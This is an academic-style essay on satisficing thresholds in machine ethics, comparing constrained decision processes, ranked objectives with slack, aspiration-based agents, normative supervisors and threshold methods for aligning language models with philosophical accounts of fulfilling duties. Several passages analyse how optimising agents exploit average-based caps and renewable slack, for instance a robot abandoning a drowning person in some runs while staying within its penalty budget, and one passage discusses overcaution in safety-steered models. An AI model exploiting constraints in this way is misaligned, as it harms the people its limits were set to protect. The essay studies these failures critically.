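The objection also applies to the robot's absolute threshold, although Hurka finds absolute-level satisficing attractive for pleasure and contentment. Hurka's level describes how well off people are, and a drowning person is far below any reasonable level. The robot's threshold instead applies to an action's expected return. If the person is within reach, a certain rescue has an expected return of 1 and an action with a 30% chance of losing them has an expected return of 0.7, so both pass at τ = 0.6.

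A comparative standard does not prevent endless waiting either, because a robot that gives up a little return at every step can end up losing all of it. In *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) worked out how large the total loss can get. Their agents may fall short of the best return for a more important objective by a set amount, called *slack*, to do better on a less important one. In their example, a partly self-driving car looks for the fastest route when the driver is alert, but may accept a somewhat longer trip to use roads on which it can drive itself. When the driver is tired, it puts those roads first and allows no slack. If the agent may give up an amount η at each step, the total loss can reach η/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is ten times η when γ is 0.9. To keep the total loss within δ,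 Wray and colleagues therefore allow a loss of only (1 − γ)δ per step.

For the robot at the bridge, one wait reduces the value from 0.729 to 0.656, a loss of about 0.073. Ten times that is 0.729, the entire value of the rescue, and a robot that waits forever does lose all of it. To guarantee that the robot keeps even half the value, the slack could be at most about 0.036 per step, which is too small to allow a single wait. Any slack large enough to let the robot wait once for the bystander therefore does not guarantee that it will ever set off. Tercan and Prabhu argue more generally that slack small enough to provide the guarantee is usually too small to be useful.

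## How do other machine designs set a standard to be met?

The fulfilment threshold and its comparative version both test one action at a time and start afresh at each step, which is how a robot can wait forever. Some other designs set a standard for a whole run, from the starting state to the end, or track how much of an allowance the agent has used. They also differ in what the agent maximises once it meets the standard.

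| Design | What has a limit | Over what period | What the agent still maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfilment threshold | Expected return for one duty | From the next action onwards, tested afresh at every step | The delivery or the rescue, depending on how it chooses among passing actions |
| Constrained decision process | Expected total penalty | The whole run | Return for the task |
| Ranked objectives with slack | Shortfall from the best value for the higher objective | From the next action onwards, tested afresh at every step | The lower objective |
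| Aspiration set | Expected total of each chosen measure | The whole run, with the target updated at every step | Nothing |
| Ethical environment | Norm violations, with a limit of zero | The whole run | Praiseworthy conduct, then the task |
| Normative supervisor | Violations by the next action | One step | Return for the task |

### A cap on the total penalty

A *constrained decision process* has a cost function as well as a reward function. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cumulative cost stays within a limit. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) uses this form to model prima facie duties, the philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that can conflict with and outweigh one another. A developer gives each duty a penalty for neglecting it and sets one tolerance, τ, for the whole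 run. A policy is acceptable if its expected total penalty is at most τ, whereas Dargasz's τ sets a minimum level of performance.

To find the best acceptable policy, Svegliato and colleagues describe a policy by its *occupancy measures*. The measure μ(s, a) is the discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. With a discount factor of 0.9, an action taken in the same state on the first and third steps has a measure of 1 + 0.81, or 1.81. The planner then solves this problem:

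maximise Σ μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

subject to Σ μ(s, a) × P(s, a) ≤ τ

R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s, a) is the expected penalty for the duties that action leads the agent to neglect. Further equations constrain the measures μ so that the agent acts in a state only as often as it arrives there. The problem is linear because each μ is only multiplied by a fixed number, so standard linear programming finds the exact optimum. In the resulting policy, the agent takes each action in a state with a probability equal to that action's share of the state's total μ.

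In the bridge world, suppose the robot incurs a penalty of 1 for every step that someone is in the water, again with a discount factor of 0.9. The total penalty is then 3.44 for a rescue on the fourth step, 4.10 on the fifth, 4.69 on the sixth, and 10 if the robot never rescues the person. With a tolerance of 4.5, the robot may wait one step for the bystander to pass, but waiting forever far exceeds the limit. The penalty has to continue after a death, because otherwise a quick drowning would incur a smaller penalty than a slow rescue.

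The cap applies to an average, however, so the robot could also stay within 4.5 by rescuing the person on the fourth step 84% of the time and abandoning them the other 16%. It would have a reason to do this whenever skipping the rescue made the delivery faster.

### What the agent does with its tolerance

Svegliato and colleagues call the loss from complying with moral requirements the *price of morality*. They measure it as the largest difference in expected task return, across all states, between the best policy overall and the best morally acceptable one.

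The loss in value from following moral constraints was measured in simulations of a self-driving car crossing a small city. On each road the car could drive at the speed limit, or 10 mph below or above it, and pedestrian traffic was heavy one time in five. The car neglected a duty of careful driving if it drove above the limit, or at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. It neglected a lesser duty of smooth driving if it drove below the limit when there were few pedestrians. The table gives the loss as a percentage of the value of the best unconstrained policy, and includes two outright bans for comparison.

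| Rule | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Never above the speed limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Never above the limit, nor at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |

Raising the tolerance from 3 to 9 cut the price by half or more on the first two trips, but by less than a quarter on the third. In the policy the paper illustrates for one trip, the car with a tolerance of 9 drove carefully on every road except the first, where it drove at the speed limit in heavy traffic and sometimes exceeded it in light traffic. The average over the trip was acceptable, but the extra risk fell on the pedestrians on that one street.

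In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics had to make the car meet moral requirements. It could drive above the limit in light traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average, and it could never drive above the limit in heavy traffic. Each expert tried once by changing the car's rewards and once by defining duties, penalties and a tolerance. All the policies built from duties met the requirements and were optimal for the trip. Most of those built from rewards were either too aggressive or slower than necessary. Development took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards.

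Seven people is a small sample, and the requirement was already a cap, which favoured the method designed for caps. The result does show a maximiser using all of the tolerance it was given. Every car built from duties committed exactly one violation, the most the experts' requirement allowed, because each violation saved time.

### Slack between ranked objectives

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, object that constrained decision processes cannot rank objectives by priority. In the driving example, the penalties for both duties are added together, so a car can commit a few serious lapses to avoid many minor ones. With *lexicographic* methods, the agent instead keeps only the actions that are best for the most important objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them.

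Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, built an agent of this kind that learns two action values, one for its task and one for the violations it should expect. In this example from the dissertation, each expected violation counts as −1:

| Action | Violation value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

A strict agent takes action a. Alcaraz also describes a version with a margin δ, in which the agent keeps every action whose violation value is within δ of the best. With δ = 0.3, actions a and c both remain, and the agent takes c because it is better for the task. The margin also prevents small training errors from determining the choice, since values such as 0.999 and 0.998 count as equal. That would help at the bridge, where going and waiting have similar values.

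Alcaraz suggests a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions as an alternative to a fixed margin. At 10%, the margin here is 0.1 and only action a passes. But suppose the agent could also take an action with 10 expected violations. The margin then grows to 1, b passes, and the agent takes it. Adding a terrible option that nobody would choose has made a bad one acceptable. A margin based on the best action alone avoids this.

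Alcaraz tested a simulated taxi that was not allowed to drive on the pavement, setting δ to 1 so that the agent could tolerate one violation. The taxi cut across a pavement tile and earned more reward than the strict version. However, the selection rule does not record that the taxi has used its one violation. The violation value counts only future violations, and the full margin applies again at the next step, so in a city with a shortcut on every block, the taxi could take them all. A cap on the total penalty would eventually be used up, but slack is renewed at every step, which is why Wray and colleagues had to make their allowance per step so small.

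### A target that the agent carries forward

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) avoids the problem by giving the agent a memory of what it still has to achieve. The agent receives one or more measures of what happens during a run and an *aspiration set*, the range in which their expected totals should fall. For example, someone might ask it to buy ten pieces of fruit for no more than a euro each.

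Before acting, the agent works out which expected totals it could still reach from each state and after each action. At every step it then does the following:

1. It selects candidate actions and gives each one a target that is still within reach after that action. It sets the probabilities of the candidates so that, on average, their targets fall within the current target.
2. It draws one of these actions at random and carries it out.
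3. It takes account of what the action has added to the totals and sets a new target for the state it has reached, again making sure that the target is within reach.

Because the agent never adopts a target it cannot reach, the expected totals at the end fall within the original range.

Suppose the robot at the bridge has to keep the person's time in the water to five steps, and the quickest rescue takes four. The bystander never moves, and for now the robot does not randomise.

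| What the robot has done | Steps left in the target | Quickest rescue from here | May it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| Waited once | 4 | 4 | No |

A fixed fulfilment threshold would give the same verdict in both rows. After waiting, the robot with a target has one fewer step to spare and now has to set off.

As with the cap on penalties, the guarantee concerns an average. A robot that randomised could take four steps half the time and six the other half, and still average five. The guarantee also applies only if the starting target is achievable. If the person is six steps away, no policy can keep the total to five. The proof also requires a finite world with known probabilities in which the agent never returns to an earlier state. Including the time in the description of each state would satisfy the last condition, but Dargasz's robot isn't given the probabilities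 and has to learn by trial and error. Dima and colleagues think their method could work with learned estimates, and report encouraging preliminary results for a single measure.

Dima and colleagues designed this agent not to maximise any measure of success, because an agent that maximises a flawed measure may find an extreme or senseless way to score highly. The rescue reward as printed is flawed in this way, since it is also given when the last person drowns. Their agent can instead use its remaining freedom to be cautious, for example by staying close to a policy already known to be acceptable.

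The drawback is that the agent may aim too low. If the original target is "at least this much", the agent starts as an ordinary satisficer, but as it updates its target, the range can shrink until it excludes the best achievable result. That may be sensible when someone has asked for a certain number of oranges, but it is hard to justify for a rescue when nobody is in the way.

### Zero violations and the greatest good

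The combined-reward agent that waited at the bridge comes from a design with no tolerance. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call a policy ethical only if it never breaks a norm and earns the maximum possible reward for praiseworthy actions. The agent should follow the ethical policy that best serves its own task. They set the weight on the ethical reward just high enough that only such a policy is optimal.

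Their example is a game in which an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside, possibly hitting another agent, or take the time to carry it to a bin.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Optimal when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.5 | Below 5.2 |
| Obey the norm against hitting others | 1.43 | 0.12 | Between 5.2 and 7 |
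| Always carry the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | Above 7 |

The last boundary comes from comparing the second and third policies. With an ethical weight w, the third is better when 0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w, which simplifies to w > 7.

The second policy breaks no norm and also does some good. A designer who thought this was enough could get it by setting the weight to 6. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues require the third, under which the agent earns less than half the task return it would earn under the second. They concede that their definition may seem too restrictive, but defend it as necessary for the guarantee they want to prove. The guarantee also depends on assuming that at least one ethical policy exists, so they set aside dilemmas in which every option breaks a norm.

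### When full compliance is impossible

Any firm limit is a problem when no policy can meet it. If every policy's total penalty exceeds the tolerance, the linear program has no solution. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and leave the developer to reconsider it. That is reasonable at the design stage, but a robot already at the river would have no policy to follow.

Agents that learn under constraints can fail more dramatically. They often give the constraint a weight and raise that weight for as long as they exceed the limit. In an experiment in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent was required never to touch the ground, which was impossible. The weight kept growing until the agent's performance collapsed. Keeping the weights in proportion to one another prevented the collapse, but the constraint remained impossible to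 satisfy.

One remedy is to rank the failures. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) choose the policy with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is the probability of an outcome after which someone could fairly object that a better choice had been foreseeable. Some policy always has the lowest score, so the agent always has one to follow. In their example, a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. If it makes the beauty product, someone can object that it passed up the chance to save lives, but nobody can fairly object if the research fails, because the risk was worth taking.

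Neufeld's *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) describes a *normative supervisor* that counts violations instead. The supervisor filters a trained agent's actions. At each step, it translates the situation and the applicable norms into a formal logic, and a theorem prover determines which actions would violate a norm. Like Dargasz's shield, the supervisor removes those actions. If every action would violate a norm, it leaves only the actions with the fewest violations.

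Neufeld tested the supervisor on the computer game Pac-Man, with a rule against eating ghosts, which normally earns points. In 1,000 games on the standard maze, an agent trained to play safely won 91.4% and ate about 20 ghosts in all, while one that had learned to go after ghosts won 90.7% and ate about 43. All of these violations happened when Pac-Man had no permitted move left, typically because it was trapped between two ghosts. In a miniature maze the agent ate no ghosts, but its share of wins fell from 68.5% to 46.6%.

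The supervisor could not keep Pac-Man out of the traps because it checks only the next action. Alcaraz points out that a supervised agent may take a series of permitted steps towards a violation it can no longer avoid, when a smaller violation earlier would have been better. Counting violations also treats them all alike. At the bridge, pushing the bystander and abandoning the drowning person would each count as one, so the robot would need a separate ranking to choose between them.

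In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) had already used the supervisor during training to decide when to punish the agent. An agent trained this way can learn to foresee violations, and the 2023 dissertation concludes that training and step-by-step filtering work best together.

Neufeld's logic can also represent duties that arise only after another duty has been broken. In a second game, a merchant travelling through a forest must stay out of dangerous areas but cannot avoid crossing one. Under the supervisor, the merchant entered the area, gave up its goods when attacked (as a secondary norm required), and took the safe route when it next had a choice. Dargasz's formula implies nothing about what the robot owes the person after a failure.

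### Thresholds for language models

Language models can likewise be designed either to maximise several objectives or merely to satisfy some of them. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) takes the idea of satisficing directly from Simon. Its method, SITAlign, makes responses as helpful as possible while keeping harmlessness or another quality above a threshold. It steers the model as it writes, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, without retraining it.

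SITAlign's formula is close to Dargasz's. For each possible next token, SITAlign estimates the expected harmlessness score of the finished response, which is an action value. The average of these values, weighted by each token's probability under the model, has to reach the threshold. A single token may therefore fall below the threshold, whereas Dargasz's test applies to every action separately.

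To show that a threshold makes sense, the paper reports a test in which responses were scored from −36 to 0 and the model GPT-4 judged whether they were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring −12 or more to be harmless. When SITAlign maximised helpfulness with a threshold on harmlessness, it beat the leading method for combining several objectives by 22.3% in the rate at which GPT-4 judged its responses at least as helpful. With a threshold on humour instead, the margin was about 10%.

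*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that reasons before it answers. The share of safe responses rose steeply as the safety score approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%. The paper concludes that pushing the score higher would only make the model overcautious and its reasoning worse. This is a stronger argument for a threshold than any in the bridge case, where every step saved still shortens the person's time in the water. But about one response in ten above the threshold was still unsafe, and a higher threshold would not have removed those responses, because the score no longer distinguished them from safe ones.

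A third method sets its limit over a much longer period. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, cap the expected harm averaged over all prompts and responses. They turn this cap into a price λ and score each response by

helpfulness − λ × harm

Raising the penalty on harm never increases the average harm, so a simple search on a small set of sample prompts can find the penalty at which the average just meets the cap. The model then writes several complete responses, and the method selects the one with the best score. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than the other ways of steering a model without retraining it, and came close to methods that do retrain it. When the score guides the choice of each token instead, the penalty corresponds only approximately to the cap.

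Once the weight on harm is set, there is no limit on how harmful an individual response can be. Suppose one response has a helpfulness of 5 and a harm of 2, and another has a helpfulness of 4 and no harm. The harmful response scores 4.2 with a weight of 0.4, which is higher than the other's 4, but only 3.8 with a weight of 0.6. A sufficiently helpful response can do any amount of harm, provided that other responses keep the average down. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the same form of weighted sum, but they choose the weight so that no gain for the task can ever justify a violation. Chittepu and colleagues choose theirs to allow a set amount of harm on average, and they warn that the calibration may be off if real prompts differ from the sample. If users ask riskier questions than the sample contained, average harm can rise above the cap under the same weight.

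## Can a duty be fulfilled only approximately?

A cap on average harm lets a language model give one bad response if its other responses are good enough. Dargasz's threshold lets a robot finish a rescue a step late. Either might count as fulfilling a duty approximately, but "approximately" can mean at least four different things. The table illustrates each meaning with a debtor who owes 100 by Friday and with the robot at the river.

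| What "approximately" means | The debtor | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| A result that falls short | Pays 95 | Gets the person out, but late |
| A chance below certainty | Posts 100 in cash, knowing that one letter in twenty goes missing | Takes a crossing that succeeds 95% of the time |
| Compliance on most occasions | Owes 100 instalments and pays 95 of them | Rescues 95 people out of 100 |
| An estimate that may be wrong | Counts the notes in poor light and believes they come to 100 | Trusts a network that overrates an action |

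Three of these debtors could report a figure of 95%, but their creditors are in different positions. The creditor who receives 95 is certainly 5 short. The creditor waiting for the letter will probably get everything but might get nothing. The creditor owed instalments has received 95 of them and can name the five that are missing. Neither the debtor with the banknotes nor the creditor knows whether the debt has been paid in full.

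### The missing five

Most moral philosophers hold that an action is either right or wrong, with nothing in between. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, explains this by sorting moral concepts into families. *Deontic* concepts include "required", "permitted" and "forbidden", while *evaluative* ones include "good", "bad" and "better". Evaluative properties such as goodness are *gradable*, meaning they have comparative and superlative forms and accept words like "very" and "somewhat". Basic deontic properties are not gradable, so one action is never "more required" than another, and no action is "somewhat forbidden". Berker cites a 2006 psychology study whose participants rated actions from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), and asks what a 3 or a 5 could possibly mean.

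Knoks and Slavkovik apply this distinction to reinforcement learning, adding that reasons are gradable too, since one reason can favour an action more strongly than another. Because rewards come in amounts, they conclude that a reward cannot represent rightness and is better understood as measuring how good an action is in some respect. They instead count an action as right if it belongs to the optimal policy. Dargasz's strict robot works the same way, with one action in each state that fulfils the duty.

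Thresholds are an ordinary way to divide a gradable quantity in two. A fairground ride, for example, may admit only people above a certain height. But Berker lists "good enough" among the evaluative concepts, so moving from "good enough" to a fulfilled duty requires the further premise that anything this good fulfils the duty. Dargasz's formula makes that premise true by definition, but it still needs a defence for each duty.

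Berker also observes that whether an action is permitted or required usually depends on the alternatives, whereas whether it is good does not. (The summary table in Knoks and Slavkovik has this the wrong way round.) A fixed threshold of 0.6 applies to each action alone, as a judgement of goodness does, so a rescue with an expected return of 0.531 can fail it even when the robot can do nothing better. The comparative test sets the threshold at a fraction of the best available return, which makes it more like a judgement about what is required.

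On the all-or-nothing view, a debtor who pays 95 of the 100 owed has not paid the debt. Value, harm and blame come in degrees, so paying 95 is better than paying 50, does less harm and deserves less blame. But the duty remains until the creditor receives the last 5 or gives up the claim to it. English courts have similarly held since *Pinnel's Case* (1602) that paying a smaller sum on the due date does not by itself discharge a larger debt.

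A debtor who has paid 95 of the 100 they owe seems to have done most of their duty. The all-or-nothing view can accept this by treating the debt as 100 separate duties to pay 1 each, of which the debtor has fulfilled 95 and breached five. Dividing the duty this way works for money because every unit is worth something to the creditor, but it doesn't work for a rescue, since a robot that drags someone most of the way to the riverbank and then lets go still leaves them in the river.

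### Success, effort and prospects

The debtor who posts the cash raises a different problem, because nobody yet knows whether the payment will arrive. Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, examines it through an example from W. D. Ross. You borrow a book and promise to return it by Friday. There are three accounts of what would fulfil the promise:

- **Success:** the owner has the book by Friday. Ross held this view in 1930.
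- **Effort:** you try to get the book there by Friday. Ross moved to this view in 1939, persuaded by the philosopher H. A. Prichard.
- **Best prospect:** you do whatever is most likely to get the book there by Friday. Zimmerman defends this view.

In 1930 Ross accepted that someone who promises to send a book fulfils the promise if and only if the book arrives, however carefully or carelessly they packed it. "Success and failure are the only test," Ross wrote. Care still bears on whether the sender behaved well, but Ross treated that as a separate question from whether the sender did what duty required.

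A duty cannot be 95% fulfilled on any of the three accounts. If success is the test, the debtor has fulfilled the duty if the money arrives and failed if it doesn't, and the 95% is how confident anyone can be beforehand that it will arrive. If effort is the test, a debtor who really intends the money to arrive has done everything required. If the best prospect is the test, the debtor has fulfilled the duty only if no safer method was available. If the debtor could have used a bank transfer, posting the cash would fail this test even if the cash arrived.

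None of these accounts gives a threshold either. Zimmerman's view is closest to the strict robot's rule, which is to take the action with the best prospects. Dargasz's proposal needs a fourth account, on which you fulfil a duty by doing something likely enough to succeed. That may well be a sensible standard for agents acting under uncertainty, but it still needs an argument for how much risk of failure is acceptable.

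### Duties that leave room

A person who does less than the maximum may still have done everything the duty requires. Berker imagines someone who can save a life with either of two antidotes. Giving the first is permitted but not required, and Berker denies that this puts it halfway between required and forbidden. The duty is to give one antidote or the other, and either fulfils it completely. Similarly, a debtor who may pay on either Tuesday or Thursday fulfils the duty completely, rather than approximately, by paying on Thursday.

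The robot's duty could be to get the person out before they come to harm. A rescue on the fifth step may then fulfil the duty as completely as one on the fourth, and a threshold that allows five steps defines the duty. But if the duty is to rescue as fast as possible, as Dargasz assumes for the strict robot, the same threshold excuses a breach. The formula is the same in both cases, so the judge who sets the threshold needs to know which duty they have in mind.

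Immanuel Kant distinguished *perfect* duties, such as paying debts and keeping promises, from *imperfect* duties, such as helping people in distress. According to *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), an imperfect duty prescribes a *maxim*, roughly a standing aim such as the happiness of others, but leaves latitude in what to do for it and how much. Giving to a hospital but not to a school therefore doesn't count as fulfilling only half the duty.

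Kant's readers disagree about how much latitude this gives. Thomas Hill defended a generous reading in *Kant on Imperfect Duty and Supererogation* (1971), on which a person may sometimes pass up a chance to help because they would rather do something else, provided they help on other occasions. Stricter readers stress Kant's warning that the latitude only allows one duty to limit another, as when someone helps their parents before other people, and does not permit exceptions to the maxim.

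Both readings allow the robot to wait for a bystander to leave the bridge, because it is delaying out of a duty not to push people. They differ on the detour to deliver the package while someone is stuck in the water but cannot drown. The generous reading could allow the detour for convenience, but the strict reading allows it only if the delivery is itself a duty, perhaps because somebody promised it to a customer. If the two delays are equally long, a threshold on the rescue's return permits both or neither, because the calculation does not include the robot's reason for the delay.

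On the generous reading, helpers may choose when to help, so a robot that saved someone this morning could ignore a person drowning now. A Kantian who wants to avoid this has to treat a rescue that only one agent can carry out as a stricter duty than general helpfulness. That stricter duty is owed to a particular person, so helping most of the time would hardly fulfil it, even though it can fully satisfy a duty to be charitable.

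### When one duty outweighs another

Kant holds that perfect duties allow no exceptions in favour of imperfect ones. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, rejects both this view and the theory that the only duty is to produce the most good. He thinks you should break a promise to meet a friend for some trivial purpose if doing so would let you prevent a serious accident, but that you should keep the promise if breaking it would produce only as much good.

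According to Ross, each promise creates a *prima facie*, or pro tanto, duty. Your actual duty depends on everything morally important in the situation, and Ross offers no formula for weighing these considerations. Keeping a promise normally comes before helping strangers, unless helping would do a great deal of good and the promise is comparatively trivial. The judge's fixed ranking at the bridge does not allow this weighing.

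Ross also considers the duty not to injure people generally more binding than the duty to help them, and says that we should not normally kill one person to keep another alive. The judge in Dargasz's experiments ranked the duty to help above the duty not to injure. Ross might still have accepted pushing the bystander if the bystander was sure to be pulled out unharmed.

An agent who breaks the promise in order to prevent the accident has acted rightly, but has not kept the promise even approximately. According to Ross, we still recognise the duty to keep it. In the full text of *The Right and the Good* (1930), from which the chapter comes, Ross adds that we feel compunction, though not shame, and that we ought to make it up to the person we let down. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child. The broken promise helps to explain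 why the rescuer feels the need to apologise despite having acted rightly.

In the bridge example, the choice of τ also determines whether the robot has anything to answer for afterwards. With τ = 0.6, waiting a step counts as fulfilling the duty to rescue, so the robot has nothing to make up to the person in the water. With τ = 0.7, waiting counts as a failure, even though the robot moves in the same way and the person spends the same time in the river. If the robot waits anyway because a judge has ranked the duty not to push above the duty to rescue, it has let the drowning person down for the bystander's sake and may owe the drowning person an explanation.

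### Duties after a breach

Some duties arise only because an agent has failed in another. Ross calls those that rest on an earlier wrong *duties of reparation*. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic* (1963) that such duties are surprisingly hard to formalise. The example has four statements:

1. A certain man ought to go and help his neighbours.
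2. It ought to be the case that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These statements seem consistent, and people often face such situations. But in the standard logic of duty, statements 1 and 2 imply that he ought to tell them, while statements 3 and 4 imply that he ought not to. The conflict comes from mixing what he should do in the ideal case with what he should do given that he is staying at home. Later logicians dealt with it by tying each duty to the circumstances in which it applies.

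The robot needs duties of this kind, and a reasonable pair would be "Do not push anyone, and if you do push someone, pull them out." Dargasz's strict robot first pulls out the bystander it pushed, but only because that person is nearest. If the other person were nearer, it would rescue them first. Neufeld's merchant, which had a secondary norm for what to do when attacked, shows that a machine can represent such duties explicitly. Expected return alone cannot represent them, because it covers only future rewards and contains no record of who caused the harm.

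Amends also vary in quality. Zimmerman imagines that you have insulted Bert. Apologising in person and sending flowers with a remorseful card would be equally suitable. A short message on his answering machine would be less suitable, and buying him a new car would be unsuitable. On Ross's early view, as Zimmerman states it, an act is right with respect to the insult only if no alternative would be more suitable. This makes rightness all-or-nothing even though suitability comes in degrees, so the short message is wrong in that respect if you could have apologised in person.

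Contract law can treat a near miss as performance while still recognizing the shortfall. Under the doctrine of *substantial performance*, a builder who completes a job with minor, innocent defects can still claim the price, less compensation for the defects. In the best-known case, *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), a builder had built a country house in New York for about $77,000. The contract specified one manufacturer's pipe, but the builder mistakenly installed pipe of the same quality from others. Replacing it would have meant tearing down finished walls. The owner refused to pay the last $3,500 or so. The court allowed the builder to claim it, less any difference the pipe made to the value of the house, which was little or nothing.

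The court found both that the builder had done enough to earn the payment and that the builder had broken the contract and so owed compensation for any loss. Dargasz's formula gives only one answer, so an action that passes leaves nothing to compensate. The legal doctrine also excludes builders who deliberately fall short, whereas a threshold treats deliberate and accidental shortfalls alike. The doctrine would not help the debtor who pays 95, because compensation for the missing 5 would be the rest of the debt.

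### Can an act be partly right?

Some philosophers reject the all-or-nothing view. In *Ethics in the Gray Area*, Peterson defends the *gradualist hypothesis*, according to which some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong, rather than entirely one or the other. This is different from saying that some wrongs are more serious than others. Murder is far more serious than speeding, but both can be entirely wrong.

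Peterson, in *The Dimensions of Consequentialism*, argues that an act can be a little right and a little wrong, using a choice between two worlds. In the first, Alice has 100 units of well-being and Bob has 50. In the second, each has 60. The first world has more total well-being, 150 against 120, but the second is more equal. If neither consideration overrides the other, Peterson concludes that choosing either world is a little right and a little wrong.

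The main argument for degrees of rightness is that an all-or-nothing verdict hides the considerations that count against an act. *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness* (Andrić and Tanyi, 2015) reports Peterson's comparison of ethics with football. A team that wins 3–1 has simply won, and the loser's goal makes no difference to the outcome. Peterson thinks a moral verdict should instead reflect every consideration. On his view, calling an act right when an important consideration counts against it is a "deontic leap".

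Andrić and Tanyi reply that a moral analysis can include the outweighed consideration without degrees of rightness. We can say that creating the unequal world is right as far as well-being goes, wrong as far as equality goes and, all things considered, either right or wrong. The first two judgements preserve what Peterson fears losing, so the overall verdict does not have to repeat them. *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism* (2016) likewise defends the standard view against the charge of deontic leaps. Andrić and Tanyi's reply seems right to me in the case of the robot, because its list of triggered rules already records the overridden duty.

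Peterson's argument also gives little support to the idea that a debtor who simply pays 95 out of 100 has approximately fulfilled a duty. The argument depends on conflicting considerations, and this case has none. As Andrić and Tanyi explain, Peterson does grade acts on each consideration separately before combining the grades, so the payment could in principle receive a high grade. But well-being and equality are already matters of degree, and the argument does not show that paying a debt is too.

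The bridge case fits the theory better. Pushing the bystander is partly right, because it carries out the rescue, and partly wrong, because it involves pushing someone. Waiting spares the bystander but delays the rescue, so a gradualist could rank it as the option closest to right without calling it entirely right. The robot must still choose one action. Peterson recognises this difficulty and asks separately what a conscientious agent should do when every option is partly wrong.

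Ross's followers have had a similar argument. *More Right than Wrong* proposes dropping Ross's separate idea of actual duty and keeping only what we have most duty to do, which is a matter of degree. *What Are Prima Facie Duties?* holds that Ross did not treat duty as a matter of degree and was right not to. Even if we drop actual duty, an agent should still do what it has most duty to do, so the proposal does not support settling for an option that passes a threshold.

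### Better and worse without right and wrong

Norcross (2006), in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism*, goes further than Peterson. On this view, known as *scalar consequentialism*, actions are better or worse than their alternatives according to how much good they do, and no action is morally required. A doctor who travels to a remote village to fight an epidemic does something better than a doctor who stays at home, but neither meets or breaches a requirement.

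Norcross imagines that everyone has a duty to give 10% of their income. Smith is deciding between giving 9% and 10%, and Jones between 11% and 12%. If the extra 1% is worth $5,000 in each case, it does the same good whoever gives it. A utilitarian with time to persuade only one of them therefore has no reason to prefer Smith, although only Smith would cross the line from wrong to right. Norcross concludes that the line has no importance of its own and that any place to draw it is arbitrary, even if the duty is to do the best possible. Similarly, sports officials award medals to the top three finishers, but they could have chosen another number.

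The same objection applies to the robot's threshold. With τ = 0.6, speeding up a rescue from six steps to five raises its return from 0.590 to 0.656 and changes the verdict from failure to success. Speeding it up from five steps to four raises the return to 0.729 but doesn't change the verdict, even though the gain is slightly larger and also benefits the person in the water.

Lawlor (2009) replies in *The Rejection of Scalar Consequentialism* that there is nothing wrong with deriving right and wrong from something gradable, and that Norcross cannot show that every threshold is arbitrary. Some thresholds clearly have a reason. The creditor's claim ends at 100, and a drowning person has a last moment at which help can still save them. A threshold of 0.6 needs a reason of this kind beyond the number itself. A judge can also rank actions and still classify them as right or wrong, for example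 by holding that a slow rescue is better than none but is a breach if the robot dawdled.

Norcross addresses the argument to people who already find consequentialism attractive, and concedes that keeping a promise or killing an innocent person is not usually a matter of degree. Norcross makes an exception for beneficence, the duty to do good to others. The objection therefore applies most strongly to rescues, where Dargasz wants to use a threshold, and much less to debts and the rule against pushing.

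### What a threshold can capture

Whether a threshold on expected return treats the debtors correctly depends on the reward. The table compares two ways of rewarding payment, without discounting.

| What the debtor does | Expected return if the reward is proportional to the amount received | Expected return if only full payment earns a reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over 95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Posts 100, with a one in twenty chance of loss | 0.95 | 0.95 |

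With the proportional reward, no threshold can distinguish a certain shortfall from a small risk of losing the whole payment. At τ = 0.9 both debtors pass, and an agent that relied on the test would delete the debt from its list of duties after handing over 95, while the creditor was still owed 5. With the all-or-nothing reward, the debtor who hands over 95 rightly fails, and the threshold becomes a minimum probability of full payment. A threshold can therefore set an acceptable probability of fulfilment below 1, provided that the reward is given only for complete fulfilment.

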